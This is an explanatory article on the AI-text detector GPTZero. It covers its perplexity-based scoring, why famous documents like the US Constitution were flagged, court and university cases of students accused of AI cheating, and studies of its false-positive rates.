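# GPTZero's false positives: the US Constitution case and wrongly accused students

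## Why GPTZero flagged the US Constitution in 2023

GPTZero is an AI detector, a program that estimates whether a person or an AI model wrote a text. Edward Tian, then a student at Princeton University, put it online at the start of January 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Teachers were already hearing of students handing in ChatGPT's work as their own. Michigan Public (2023) reported that GPTZero had more than 30,000 users within a week, enough to crash the app. In *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*, Tian later put the first week's users at half a million. The first version rated only the text as a whole. According to The Daily Princetonian, Tian and a few recent Princeton graduates released a version on 15 January that also highlighted the sentences it rated as likely AI-written.

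A false positive is a text by a person that a detector labels as AI-written, which in a school puts an honest student under suspicion. A false negative is an AI-written text that the detector misses, which lets a cheating student go unnoticed. GPTZero became known for false positives, and the standard example was the US Constitution, which predates ChatGPT by more than two centuries. The number usually cited with that story comes from a different product. But the way GPTZero scored texts in early 2023 did make it likely to flag famous old documents, and it could also flag a student's essay for other reasons.

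### How the early version scored a text

GPTZero originally relied mainly on two measurements, perplexity and burstiness. Both are calculated using a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. *On the Generalization of Training-Based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (Han Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) describes the scoring model as an adapted version of GPT-2, a much smaller predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT. GPTZero used this model for every text, regardless of which AI system might have produced it.

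The scoring model goes through the text from left to right. At each point it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the detector looks up the probability of the token that actually comes next in the text. Tian's example is a sentence that begins "Hi there, I am an AI". The word "assistant" is a likely continuation and gets a high probability, while "potato" gets a very low one.

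Perplexity turns these probabilities into one number for the whole passage. For a passage of N words:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

Perplexity is calculated by averaging the logarithms of the words' probabilities, flipping the sign and exponentiating. The result equals one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. If the model has more or less memorised a passage, the typical word might have a probability of 0.9, giving a perplexity of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, close to the minimum of 1. If the typical word has a probability of 0.05, as it might in ordinary prose, the perplexity is 20, the same as if the model were choosing at random among 20 equally likely words at every step. Because the average is taken over logarithms, a single very unlikely word can raise the perplexity considerably. If ten words each have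 a probability of 0.9, lowering just one of them to 0.0001 raises the perplexity from 1.1 to about 2.8.

Burstiness measures how much perplexity varies from sentence to sentence. GPTZero scored each sentence separately and, according to Xu and colleagues, took the standard deviation of the scores. Tian reasoned that anyone may write one machine-like sentence by accident, but people vary their wording and sentence structure over a document, whereas a language model picks every word by the same rule, so its perplexity stays even.

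Low perplexity together with low burstiness suggested AI writing. Tian said that, as a rough guide, a perplexity above 85 more likely than not meant a human author, but he added that no absolute scale exists. Perplexity depends on the scoring model as much as on the text, since a stronger model predicts most prose better and gives it a lower score. GPTZero's *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?* describes the two measurements as working alongside several other features of the document, until the company dropped both in autumn 2023.

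In GPTZero's second week, the screenwriter John August tested it on two short explanations of what a manager does for screenwriters, one by a person and one by ChatGPT (*Which of these answers was written by AI?*, 2023). GPTZero classified both correctly. The human text had an overall perplexity of 41, and its highest-scoring sentence reached 219. ChatGPT's text had an overall perplexity of 11, and its highest-scoring sentence reached 49.

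The score of 219 for "In brief, a manager manages your career" is a little surprising, because the sentence is such plain English. It is short and opens the text, so the model probably had very little context to predict it from. A spike like that counted as a sign of human authorship, and the overall figure of 41 was well below Tian's 85. A person could easily have written a longer, smoother first sentence that produced no spike.

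GPTZero labels a passage as AI-written when its perplexity is low, but one sentence in Xu and colleagues' description of the method mistakenly says high. The error may have arisen because their formula leaves out the minus sign, and without it a higher number does mean a more predictable text. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, confirms that GPT-2 and similar models assign systematically lower perplexity to AI text than to human text.

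### Which detector flagged which text

The Constitution story spread through screenshots on Twitter in the spring of 2023. K.C. Sabreena Basheer (2023), in *AI-Detector Flags US Constitution as AI-Generated*, described two results on 24 April. A detector named ZeroGPT rated the Constitution 92.15% AI-written, and another, which Basheer does not name, rated it 59%. Basheer does not say which passage either user pasted in, and reports no result from GPTZero.

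ZeroGPT and GPTZero are separate products, and people have confused them from the start. Basheer's article wrongly says that OpenAI made ZeroGPT, and a blog post that links to the article attributes the 92% to GPTZero. The Constitution's 92.15% score came from ZeroGPT.

In March 2023, the student newspaper The California Aggie published Rachel Gauer's *Student, faculty discuss the use of AI detectors at universities*, which quoted an anonymous undergraduate at the University of California, Davis, who had been accused of using ChatGPT. The student said their sister had tested GPTZero on 247 documents, and it had labelled the second chapter of Genesis as entirely AI-written. According to the student, GPTZero wrongly flagged 40% of the documents.

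This test was informal, and the published account is second-hand, from someone with a stake in the result. Gauer does not list the documents or give their lengths. If people wrote all 247, the sister found a false-positive rate (the share of human-written texts that a detector labels as AI-written) of 40%, or about 99 documents. If AI wrote some of them, the rate among the human-written ones was even higher. If the sample included a lot of scripture and other classics, they would have raised the rate for reasons that have little to do with coursework. The test is decent evidence that false positives were easy to find in early 2023, but it can't support an estimate of how often GPTZero would wrongly flag a student's essay.

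Several detectors have misclassified the Declaration of Independence. In September 2023, the security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Detecting AI-Generated Text*, quoted OpenAI's admission that a detector it had tried to train labelled both Shakespeare and the Declaration as AI-generated. According to The Dallas Express, the news site Decrypt ran a segment of the Declaration through four detectors in October 2024. ZeroGPT gave the worst result, rating the segment 97.93% AI. GPTZero also failed to identify it as fully human, while Grammarly and QuillBot classified it correctly. GPTZero had replaced its early method by then, so perplexity and burstiness cannot have directly caused its error.

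The Dallas Express ran some Texan documents through ZeroGPT. The tool rated the Texas Declaration of Independence of 1836 as 86.54% AI, but rated Sam Houston's inaugural address as president of the Republic of Texas, from the same year, as 0%. So archaic language alone is not enough to make a detector flag a text.

### Why a memorised text looks machine-written

The usual explanation is that the Constitution appears repeatedly in the text language models learn from. During training, a model adjusts itself each time it predicts a word badly. If it sees the same passage often enough, it becomes able to reproduce it almost word for word, and researchers call the passage memorised. The link to GPTZero was public from the first week, when KQED's *A college student created an app* explained how the tool worked by contrasting text that perplexes the model with text that is familiar to it from training.

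Low perplexity also lowers burstiness. Perplexity cannot fall below 1, so if every sentence in a passage scores close to 1, the scores can barely differ. A memorised document therefore fails both of the early tests, even if its sentences seem varied to a human reader.

*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans et al., 2024) measured the effect on eleven texts that language models had probably memorised. It scored them with Falcon-7B-Instruct, a newer and larger model than GPT-2. The paper reports logarithms of perplexity, and the table converts five of these to plain perplexity and the typical probability of each token.

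| Text | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Constitution | 0.67 | 1.95 | 0.51 |
| "I have a dream" speech | 1.00 | 2.7 | 0.37 |
| "Blowin' in the Wind" (Bob Dylan) | 1.12 | 3.1 | 0.33 |
| *A Tale of Two Cities*, first chapter | 2.72 | 15 | 0.07 |
| "To Fall in Love With You" (Bob Dylan, unreleased) | 3.30 | 27 | 0.04 |

The two Dylan songs are the closest thing here to a controlled comparison. They have the same songwriter, but one is famous and the other was never released, and the famous one has about a ninth of the perplexity. This is what we would expect if repetition in the training data drives the score, though it is only one pair of songs. The Dickens chapter must also be in the training data many times, yet it scores 15, so presence in the data does not seem to be enough on its own. The three texts at the top are ones that people constantly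 quote and reprint.

These numbers don't apply directly to GPTZero. A small model like GPT-2 memorises less than Falcon does, so the Constitution's perplexity on the early GPTZero was probably higher than 1.95. The effect should still be in the same direction. *Why Perplexity and Burstiness Fail to Detect AI* (Emi, 2025) treats the flagging of the Declaration of Independence as a typical error of detectors that rely on these two measurements. Bradley Emi wrote it for Pangram, which sells a competing detector.

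Hans and colleagues also built a detector, Binoculars, to correct for a different weakness of raw perplexity. It divides a text's log-perplexity by a measure of how unpredictable a second model's guesses are on the same text, and classifies scores below about 0.90 as machine-written. Even with this correction, the Constitution scored 0.76, the most machine-like result of the eleven texts. The "I have a dream" speech and a snippet from the *Cosmos* series also scored below the threshold, while "Blowin' in the Wind" scored just above it.

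GPTZero arguably worked as designed when it flagged the Constitution. Chatbots have memorised the preamble and will recite it when asked, so it is text that a model is likely to produce. Perplexity measures that likelihood, but the score contains no information about who first wrote the words, so it is a mistake to treat it as evidence of authorship.

The weakness that Binoculars was meant to fix produces false negatives. Hans and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Without the prompt, those two words are unlikely to appear together, and Falcon gave the paragraph a log-perplexity of 2.20, or a perplexity of about 9. On raw perplexity, the paragraph looks much more human than the US Constitution. When Hans and colleagues queried GPTZero in September 2023, it put the chance that AI wrote the paragraph at 49.71%.

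### Why a new student essay can score the same way

Memorisation explains the false positive on the Constitution well, and those on Genesis and the Declaration plausibly. It cannot explain one on an essay that a student finished last night, because that essay is not in any model's training data. If the essay has low perplexity, the reason must be the way it is written. A company could handle famous documents by checking submissions against a library of them, but this would not help the student.

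Whitney Gegg-Harrison set out the most likely reason in early 2023, in *Against the use of GPTZero and other LLM-output detection tools*. She teaches writing at the University of Rochester and has a background in computational linguistics and the psychology of language. She argues that people constantly anticipate what comes next in a sentence, and process it more easily when they anticipate correctly. Clear writers therefore make the next step easy to expect. Writing teachers recommend several ways to do this, such as putting known information before new, marking transitions, and ending an introduction with a map of what follows. A language model trained to choose likely words produces the same features. So when people follow this advice and write clear, conventional prose, their writing becomes more like machine prose by the measure GPTZero used.

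In her view, students are especially likely to be wrongly flagged. A student writing a first rhetorical analysis looks at examples and imitates how they sound, much as ChatGPT does with the same assignment. She suspected that students who don't trust their own sense of how prose should sound, including non-native English speakers, rely most on the standard devices. A separate study later examined essays by non-native speakers.

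Her evidence came partly from her own writing. GPTZero flagged a fair amount of it, often closing passages where convention is strongest, such as the roadmap at the end of an introduction or the summary of a short essay. The sample is small, she picked it herself, and she says openly that she may be an anomaly, but larger studies fit the pattern. *Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of essays by people and by ChatGPT. ChatGPT's essays fell in a narrow band, while the human essays varied much more. Perplexity separated the two groups well overall, though poorly on very short texts. *MAGE* (2023) found that the human texts which detectors mistook for AI were concentrated at the low end of the perplexity range. Those detectors were trained on labelled examples and did not use a perplexity formula, so the weakness is not peculiar to GPTZero's first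 design. GPTZero later warned in its FAQ that its classifier can sometimes flag "highly procedural text".

Gegg-Harrison goes further and argues that no tool will ever reliably tell human from machine writing by the text alone. That seems too strong. On a set of student essays, Hans and colleagues caught 88% of ChatGPT's texts using only Falcon's perplexity, with a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of the human ones, and Binoculars did better. Much depends on where a detector's makers set the cut-off, since a strict setting avoids flagging most human writers but misses more AI text.

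Only her point about who ends up in the remaining 1% still holds. If errors are concentrated in predictable prose, they do not affect writers at random. Someone who habitually writes in a plain, orderly way may be flagged repeatedly, even when the detector's average error rate looks small. At the start of the spring 2023 semester, Gegg-Harrison gave her students a note about ChatGPT that she had written herself. When she pasted it into GPTZero, it was classified as likely to be written entirely by AI, and she could not think how she would prove otherwise.

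## Students accused on the strength of a GPTZero result

Proving authorship, which had worried Gegg-Harrison, soon became a practical problem for students. In three well-documented cases involving GPTZero, the University of California, Davis cleared William Quarterman, the University of Minnesota expelled Haishan Yang, and Thierry Rignol is still suing Yale. All three say they wrote their exams without AI. In each case, someone on the teaching side grew suspicious before anyone ran GPTZero, so its score was never the only reason for the accusation.

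We can't know for certain from any of these outcomes who wrote the exam. People who monitor academic integrity point out that a dismissed charge means nobody proved misconduct, and the student may still have cheated (Mollenkamp, 2023, *How Does a Tool That Detects Cheating With ChatGPT Grapple*). To call a case a proven false positive, we would need independent evidence that the student wrote the text, which a university hearing rarely provides. A finding against the student is just as hard to interpret, because the university may have relied on other evidence, and a court that upholds the penalty usually asks only whether the university acted fairly and had reasonable grounds.

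### William Quarterman at UC Davis: cleared

In his final year, Quarterman took a take-home midterm for a history class. According to Tech & Learning's *He Was Falsely Accused of Using AI*, he checked his grade on the student portal and found a zero and an accusation that ChatGPT had written his essay. The professor was also referring him to the university's Office of Student Support and Judicial Affairs for academic dishonesty.

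Her side of the story comes mainly from university records that Quarterman gave to USA Today. UCLA Faculty Association's *AI at Davis* (2023) quotes the newspaper's account, in which she noticed that his answers bore "little resemblance to the questions" and then used detection software, including GPTZero. The software supported her suspicion. Quarterman says she found the response too general. Both are fair reasons to mark an answer down, but a student can misread a question or write vaguely without using ChatGPT. The detectors seem to have been the main reason a weak answer led to a cheating charge.

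Quarterman said he had never used ChatGPT. His father is a lawyer, his mother has a background in law and one of his sisters works in tech, and together they built a defence. He had written the essay in Google Docs, and its time-stamped edit history showed the text developing over two or three hours. The family also showed that the professor's detector flagged famous works, including Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech and parts of Genesis.

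The edit history is much stronger evidence than the detector's mistakes on famous texts, because it concerns the exam itself. It isn't conclusive, since a determined cheat could retype a chatbot's answer by hand, but it does at least show work being done. The mistakes on famous texts show only that the detector could be wrong about writing that language models had probably memorised.

The university had Quarterman speak to its honor court and eventually dropped the matter, an outcome Mollenkamp credits to the Google Docs log. Quarterman graduated on time, but he describes crying as soon as he read the accusation and then having a full-blown panic attack at home. He also thinks he was lucky in his family. He believes an international or first-generation student would have been in serious trouble without free legal advice.

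He later told Tech & Learning that he wished the professor had asked whether he wrote the essay, asked him to show how, or had him write it again. He concedes that this would still have been stressful, but "not a tenth as stressful" as what happened. It would also have brought out the edit history, which GPTZero advises teachers to look at, before the zero and the referral rather than after.

### Thierry Rignol at Yale: still open

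Rignol, a French entrepreneur based in Texas, enrolled in the Yale School of Management's executive MBA in July 2023. The disputed exam was the spring 2024 final for a course called Sourcing and Managing Funds. eDiscovery Today's *The Yale AI-Cheating Dispute That Turned into a Big Lawsuit* reports that students had four hours, timed themselves, could use books but not the internet or AI, and handed in a PDF.

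On 10 June 2024, a teaching assistant flagged Rignol's exam, the only one of 72 to be flagged. It was among the highest scoring and ran to 30 pages, while almost all the others were under 20. The assistant conceded that a student could in theory write that much in the time allowed, according to the court ruling excerpted in Libertarian Guide's *No Preliminary Injunction for Yale MBA Student Suing Over Discipline* (2025). Rignol's complaint, quoted in Poets&Quants for Execs' *Denying Alleged AI Use, EMBA Student Sues Yale SOM Over Year-Long Suspension*, puts more weight on style, saying the answers drew attention for "near perfect punctuation and grammar and elaborate formatting".

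The next day, K. Geert Rouwenhorst, a professor on the course, wrote to an administrator that some essay answers scored high on a detector he called "ChatGPTzero", which Rignol's complaint identifies as GPTZero. At least one answer also overlapped substantially with what ChatGPT produced from simple prompts. Rignol had done relatively poorly on question 5, where AI tools were least helpful. That last point is suggestive, but if question 5 was simply the hardest, many honest students would do worse on it too.

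The dispute was then mostly about Yale's request for the original document behind the PDF. An administrator asked for "the word version" on 30 July. Yale says Rignol ignored that request and further reminders in August, although eDiscovery Today reports that he at one point expressed confusion about what the school wanted and why. James Choi, who chaired the Honor Committee, said that in ten years on it he had never before seen a student decline to produce documents.

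At the hearing on 8 November, Rignol explained that he had no Word file because he had written the exam in Apple Pages. He sent the Pages file about an hour after the hearing. The committee then asked him to come back the same day with his laptop. He had already left campus, so he offered to come the following week. That evening Yale suspended him for a year for "not being forthcoming", without deciding whether he had used AI.

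Rignol appealed, and a deputy dean sent the AI question back to the committee. Poets&Quants for Execs' *Judge Denies Injunction in Yale EMBA Student's AI-Linked Suspension* (2025) reports that the committee then found against him, citing strong similarities between his answers and ChatGPT's, and gave him a mandatory F. The suspension was for his conduct during the investigation. GPTZero helped start the case, but on this account neither penalty was formally based on its score.

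Rignol disputes nearly all of this. He says administrators pressed him to make a false confession and that one dean suggested he could face deportation. By his account, reported in Yale Daily News, a dean asked him at a July 2024 meeting whether he had used a tool like Grammarly, consulted other students or misunderstood the rules. The dean may have simply been looking for an innocent explanation, but the alleged remark about deportation would be much harder to explain that way. Rignol also says the committee withheld key evidence, that Yale's own policies prohibit tools like GPTZero, and that the school was really punishing his conservative opinions.

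His attack on the detector resembles the Quarterman family's. He says he ran academic writing by Yale scholars, including a former president of the university, through GPTZero, and it rated selections as AI-written with "100% probability". Some of the works were more than 30 years old. If the scans are as he describes, the results for those older works are false positives, because no chatbot existed to write them. But he chose the selections himself, so we can't use them to estimate how often GPTZero makes this mistake. He also argues that the tool is biased against non-native English speakers like himself.

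Rignol sued in February 2025. The following month a federal judge allowed Yale to examine his laptop and other devices (Keller, *Yale Can Examine Student's Electronics In AI Cheating Probe*, 2025). On 5 May Judge Sarah Russell refused to order Yale to reinstate him in time to graduate with his class. She reasoned that a break until the autumn and an F on his transcript would not do irreparable harm, and that money could make up for lost earnings if he eventually won. She did not rule on whether he had cheated. *Judge Won't Enjoin Suspension In Yale Student AI Cheating Case* (Mealey's, 2025) notes that reinstatement would not have exonerated him either.

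Yale asked the court to dismiss the case, and in November 2025 the judge paused the exchange of evidence while she considered the request, according to Law360's *Rignol v. Yale University et al* (2025). By August 2026 the case had grown to 13 counts, a third amended complaint and 125 docket entries, but eDiscovery Today judged it nowhere near trial. At one hearing, a judge expressed some scepticism about Rignol's position, asking whether a reasonable person trying to cooperate would simply have replied that he used Pages.

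### Haishan Yang at the University of Minnesota: expelled

Yang's penalty was the heaviest of the three, and GPTZero's part in it is the most disputed. He grew up in Quanzhou, China, already had a doctorate in economics, and was in the third year of a PhD in health economics. On 5 August 2024 he took an eight-hour preliminary exam that he needed to pass to advance in the programme. He could use class materials, but the instructions barred "any sort of Artificial Intelligence tools" (McKenzie, 2025, *Order of Dismissal*).

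Four faculty graders doubted part of his exam. They noticed an acronym that was not in the preparatory reading, according to Minnesota Daily, the university's student newspaper. They also saw ideas the course had not covered and a style unlike his earlier writing, according to *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025), a summary by the law firm LCW. When they entered the exam questions into ChatGPT, its answers had examples and phrasing nearly identical to his, with exact matches in several places. One grader wrote that coincidence seemed extremely unlikely.

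Competent answers to the same question will share some content, so this overlap is hard to judge without knowing how closely other students' answers matched ChatGPT's. Matches in exact wording are harder to dismiss than shared ideas, though, and this was stronger evidence than a detector's percentage because anyone at the hearing could read the two texts side by side.

The professors also had an earlier incident in mind. A year before the exam, Yang had handed in homework containing the words "make it more casual, like a foreign student write but no ai". TechSpot reports that he said he had used AI only to check his English, and that he received a warning. The line looks like an instruction to a chatbot, but it isn't direct evidence about the exam, for which Yang says he decided not to use AI.

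A detector rated one section of the exam 89% likely to be AI-written and other answers below 30%. A member of the university's student advocacy service pointed this out in Yang's defense at the hearing and added that the suspect question made up only 6.6% of the exam. The uneven scores also partly count against him, because if his ordinary English tended to set off the detector, one might expect more of the exam to score high.

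Minding the Campus' *UMN Expels Student for AI Use, Yet Faculty Practices Go Unchecked* (2025) identifies the detector as GPTZero and claims that the hearing relied heavily on it, despite a warning on the last page of GPTZero's report against using the results to punish students. The article is an opinion piece openly hostile to the university. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports instead that the panel did not rely on AI-detection evidence. Her account better fits the panel's stated reasons, which were its trust in the graders' ability to recognise AI writing, along with irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony.

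Yang had more opportunity to defend himself than Quarterman initially got from his professor. He filed a 35-page response, had an advocate, and could question witnesses at a formal hearing on 15 November 2024. He accused one grader, Hannah Neprash, of altering the ChatGPT output used against him by removing a summary paragraph and a header and changing bold text to plain. A later court filing called such differences trivial. When his advocate tried to generate new ChatGPT answers during the hearing, the chair stopped the demonstration and said the committee does not create new evidence. New answers might have shown how much ChatGPT's responses vary, which is relevant to the graders' comparison. But Yang had known about the AI evidence for months and could have prepared such a test before the hearing.

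The five panel members, drawn from faculty and students, voted unanimously to expel Yang, and a vice provost upheld the decision in January 2025. Yang's academic adviser, Bryan Dowd, had told the panel that expulsion was an odd punishment for something so difficult to establish. The Cheat Sheet's *Student Says He Was Expelled Over False Accusation of AI Use* gave this objection little weight because Dowd believes AI use is impossible to prevent or detect and lets his own students use it. But his objection to the penalty has some force even for someone who trusts the graders. The panel decided only that Yang had more likely than not used AI, yet expulsion, which he called "a death penalty", ended his student immigration status and with it his legal ability to stay in the United States.

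Yang has lost the main court challenges so far. A federal court dismissed his civil rights suit on 31 October 2025, and the Minnesota Court of Appeals affirmed his expulsion on 2 February 2026. Yang had argued, among other things, that the hearing should not have admitted the AI-probability score and that the graders were biased. The appeals court found that the university had not breached its procedures and that substantial evidence supported the panel's decision. This finding is limited because the judges did not regrade the exam or test the detector, and courts generally defer to universities on academic discipline. Some of his other suits were still open when Brown reported the ruling.

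### Why Orion Newby won against Adelphi

Newby, a student at Adelphi University in New York, won in court five days before Yang lost his appeal. His professor used Turnitin rather than GPTZero, though people often mention his case alongside the GPTZero cases. The New York Supreme Court in Nassau County, a state trial court despite its name, decided the case. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) notes that some reports mistakenly call it a federal case.

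Newby, who is autistic, was a freshman in a support programme that provided tutors. In November 2024 he submitted a World Civilization essay that a tutor had helped him with. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero and reported him for using AI, citing a Turnitin score of 100%. Newby denied using AI to write it. His parents ran the essay through Grammarly's detector and ZeroGPT, and both gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written. Adelphi found him responsible anyway and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop.

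Judge Randy Sue Marber annulled the finding on 28 January 2026 and ordered the university to expunge it, for several reasons given in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026). The day after the finding, Oelze had emailed Newby to say he had expected the integrity office to make its own decision, and encouraged him to contest the charge. Marber held that this email undermined the accusation, on which the rest of the case depended. Adelphi had also denied Newby an adviser of his choice and failed to consider the two contrary detector results. Michael Lacombe, the official who issued the finding, also handled the appeal, which made the right to appeal nearly meaningless.

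Adelphi had argued that its evidence was rational and that only its academic integrity code applied, not the broader conduct code that guarantees an adviser. Marber disagreed, because nothing in the conduct code exempts plagiarism cases.

The judge found that Adelphi had to weigh the evidence before rejecting it. She did not decide that Turnitin was inaccurate or that ZeroGPT was right. Relying on ZeroGPT to prove authorship would have been strange, given its result on the Constitution. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* quotes the judge as calling the allegation "completely false", but Newsday attributes those words to Newby. Newby was cleared, like Quarterman, but the ruling does not prove that the detector's result was a false positive.

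Plagiarism Today argues that Newby won because his dispute was about what happened, while in most integrity cases both sides agree on what happened and dispute whether it broke the rules. That difference probably doesn't explain much about why he won.

 

Yang also disputed the facts, and he lost. The cases differed more clearly in procedure. Minnesota gave Yang a hearing with an advocate and witnesses, and a separate appeal, and its panel had reasons beyond a detector score. At Adelphi, there was a score and a professor who wanted someone else to look into it, and the appeal went back to the same official.

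Newby's penalty was a zero and a workshop, although a second offence could have led to suspension or expulsion. He won, but the legal fight cost his family a six-figure sum, which few students could pay to remove a first violation from their record.

### What accused students reported on Reddit

Most accusations never reach a court or a newspaper. Drexel University's *In the Age of ChatGPT, What’s It Like to Be Accused* describes an early study of accusations that students had discussed on Reddit. Tim Gorichanaz, who teaches at Drexel, analysed 49 posts by college students accused of using ChatGPT, along with the comments below them. In 38 of the posts (78%), the students said they had not used it but that a detector such as Turnitin or GPTZero had flagged their work.

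In the discussions, students asked what evidence would clear them, and others suggested saving drafts, recording the screen while writing, or running an essay through a detector and revising it until it passed. With that last precaution, an honest student ends up rewriting good sentences to suit the software. Many students also said they had lost trust in their teachers. One wrote, "Of course she trusts that AI detector more than she trusts us."

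The 78% is not a false-positive rate. Students who feel wronged have more reason to post than students who cheated and accepted the penalty, and the sample excludes honest students whom no detector flagged. Some of the 38 may also have been lying. Commenters advised accused students to keep denying it because detectors are unreliable, and that advice works equally well for students who cheated. Gorichanaz calls the sample relatively small and suggests that later research look beyond English-language Reddit. The posts also involve other detectors, so even if every denial were true, they could not show how often GPTZero misclassifies students' work.

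## How often GPTZero has mislabelled human writing in tests

To measure a false-positive rate, testers need texts they know people wrote, so most use writing from before ChatGPT's release. GPTZero did badly in some early tests, flagging two of eight news articles and about half of a set of essays by learners of English. The company replaced its method in autumn 2023, and independent tests since then have found overall false-positive rates of 2% or less. The lowest figures come from the company or from tests on writing very unlike student essays.

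### The first tests, in 2023

In January 2023 the news site Futurism tested GPTZero on 16 texts of at least 300 words, eight from its own archives and eight from ChatGPT. In *There's a Problem With That App That Detects GPT-Written Text*, Tangermann reported that GPTZero correctly identified seven of the ChatGPT texts and six of the human ones. He concluded that a teacher relying on it would falsely accuse nearly 20% of students.

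That percentage seems to be the overall error rate, three mistakes in 16, and one of the three was a ChatGPT text that GPTZero missed. GPTZero mislabelled two of the eight human texts, a false-positive rate of 25%. With so few texts, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 3% to 65%.

GPTZero had a much lower false-positive rate in another test from the same year. *On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* (2023) reports that it correctly classified 98.1% of human-written academic abstracts, a false-positive rate of about 2%. But it caught only 24.3% of ChatGPT's abstracts, and only 8.1% in the task that gave ChatGPT the most information to work from, so it was labelling most abstracts as human regardless of who wrote them. A detector that labelled every text as human would have a false-positive rate of zero and be useless, so the rate means little without the share of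 AI texts that the detector catches.

### Essays by non-native English writers

In March 2023, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested seven detectors, including GPTZero and ZeroGPT, for *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023). They used 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. For comparison, they used 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61.22% of the TOEFL essays and 5.19% of the American ones as AI-written.

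The 61% is an average across seven products. The individual rates appear in a bar chart and, according to the blog AI Weirdness, range from 48% to 75% for the non-native writers and from 0% to 12% for the native ones. GPTZero therefore mislabelled at least 48% of the TOEFL essays, or about 44 of the 91.

Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to vocabulary. Someone still learning English knows fewer words for the same idea and usually picks the most common one. That is also the word the model rates as most likely, so perplexity stays low. A fluent writer has more words to choose from, including some the model rates as less likely, and using those raises perplexity.

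A few word choices can make a large difference. Suppose a fluent writer's 100-word passage contains ten words to which the model gives a probability of 0.001. A learner replaces them with common words that have a probability of 0.1. If nothing else changes, the passage's perplexity falls by a factor of

$$\exp\left(\frac{10 \times \ln 100}{100}\right) \approx 1.58$$

so a perplexity of 50 would drop to about 32. Simpler grammar lowers it further, because the model can also predict the structure of the sentence.

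To test this explanation, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the word choice in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The average flagging rate fell from 61.22% to 11.77%, even though an AI model had now edited the essays. When ChatGPT instead simplified the American essays, the rate rose from 5.19% to 56.65%. This second result is weaker evidence of false positives, because ChatGPT had rewritten those essays.

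The sample was small and came from a single website, and the two groups differed in age and task as well as language. Still, the researchers found the same pattern in 1,574 papers accepted at a machine-learning conference whose submission deadline fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries had lower perplexity even after the researchers accounted for the papers' review scores, so the effect isn't confined to weak writing.

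### From perplexity to a trained classifier

GPTZero began changing its method soon after this result came out in April 2023. It added a deep-learning model in June 2023, according to a company post. Perplexity and burstiness together remained one of seven indicators for a while, according to Tian, and the company stopped using them in autumn 2023.

The replacement is a classifier trained on millions of documents, each labelled as written by a person or an AI model. During training, it predicts each document's label and adjusts its internal settings when the prediction is wrong. It gradually learns the features that best separate the two groups. Predictability may still be one of them, but the classifier can also learn that plain, predictable prose is often human if its training data includes enough human examples of it.

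*GPTZero* (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the company's technical paper, describes a training database of roughly 28 million documents. News accounts for 16 million of them and essays for only 234,000, under 1%, though the company can give chosen types of writing more weight in training. The classifier labels each document as human, AI or mixed, and estimates the probability that AI wrote each sentence. The mixed class removes an ambiguity in simpler detectors, where a score of 50% could mean either that AI wrote half the text or that the whole text was equally likely to be human or AI.

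A final step changes low-confidence AI and mixed verdicts to human. Adam and colleagues explain that most users never set their own threshold and that a false allegation can do real harm. The step is meant to protect human writers, even though it lets some AI text through.

In one dataset that Adam and colleagues show, the human scientific text is all lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while the AI text has normal formatting. A developer who trained a detector carelessly on this data could end up with one that treats tidy formatting as a sign of AI. GPTZero looks for such shortcuts and tries to remove them, but outsiders can't check how well it succeeds because the architecture is proprietary.

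### Independent tests since the change

Of the later independent tests, Bloomberg Businessweek's is the closest to student work. Davalos and Yin (2024), in *AI Detectors Falsely Accuse Students of Cheating*, took a random sample of 500 application essays that Texas A&M University had received in summer 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release. They obtained the essays through a public records request, so the detectors were unlikely to have trained on them. GPTZero and another detector, Copyleaks, flagged 1% to 2% as AI-written, or about five to ten essays. Davalos and Yin don't say which figure belongs to which product, or which version of GPTZero they tested. In some cases the tools reported nearly 100% certainty in a wrong answer.

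Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, used a larger and more varied sample of 1,992 human texts written before 2020. For each genre, they chose the cut-off that best separated human from AI text in their own data.

| Genre | Human texts | Average length in words | GPTZero's false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 200 | 80 | 2.4% |
| Restaurant reviews | 100 | 133 | 1.0% |
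| Blog posts | 200 | 199 | 0.5% |
| News articles | 300 | 460 | 1.0% |
| Résumés | 192 | 790 | 0% |
| Novel excerpts | 1,000 | 967 | 0.45% |

With one fixed cut-off for all genres, the false positive rate was about 0.7% wherever the cut-off was set between 0.1 and 0.9. GPTZero did worst on passages under 50 words, where the rate reached 3.3% for restaurant reviews, though the whole sample of these short passages numbered only about 160. The result for novels is encouraging after the trouble with the Constitution, because the excerpts came from old books on Project Gutenberg, a free online library that language models have probably been trained on. The six genres did not include student coursework.

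GPTZero objected that Jabarian and Imas had used the wrong number from its software. They used the average of the sentence probabilities, but users see a verdict on the whole document. The company reran the benchmark with that verdict and reported one error in 1,992, or 0.05%. The objection seems fair, but the rerun also used a newer model, version 2025-12-18-base, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from using the verdict.

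GPTZero changes often, so it matters which version a test used. In *GPTZero AI Detection Benchmarking*, Adam and Cui count 15 model releases in 2025 and complain that researchers treat detectors as if they never changed. A result for one version, good or bad, doesn't guarantee the same for the next.

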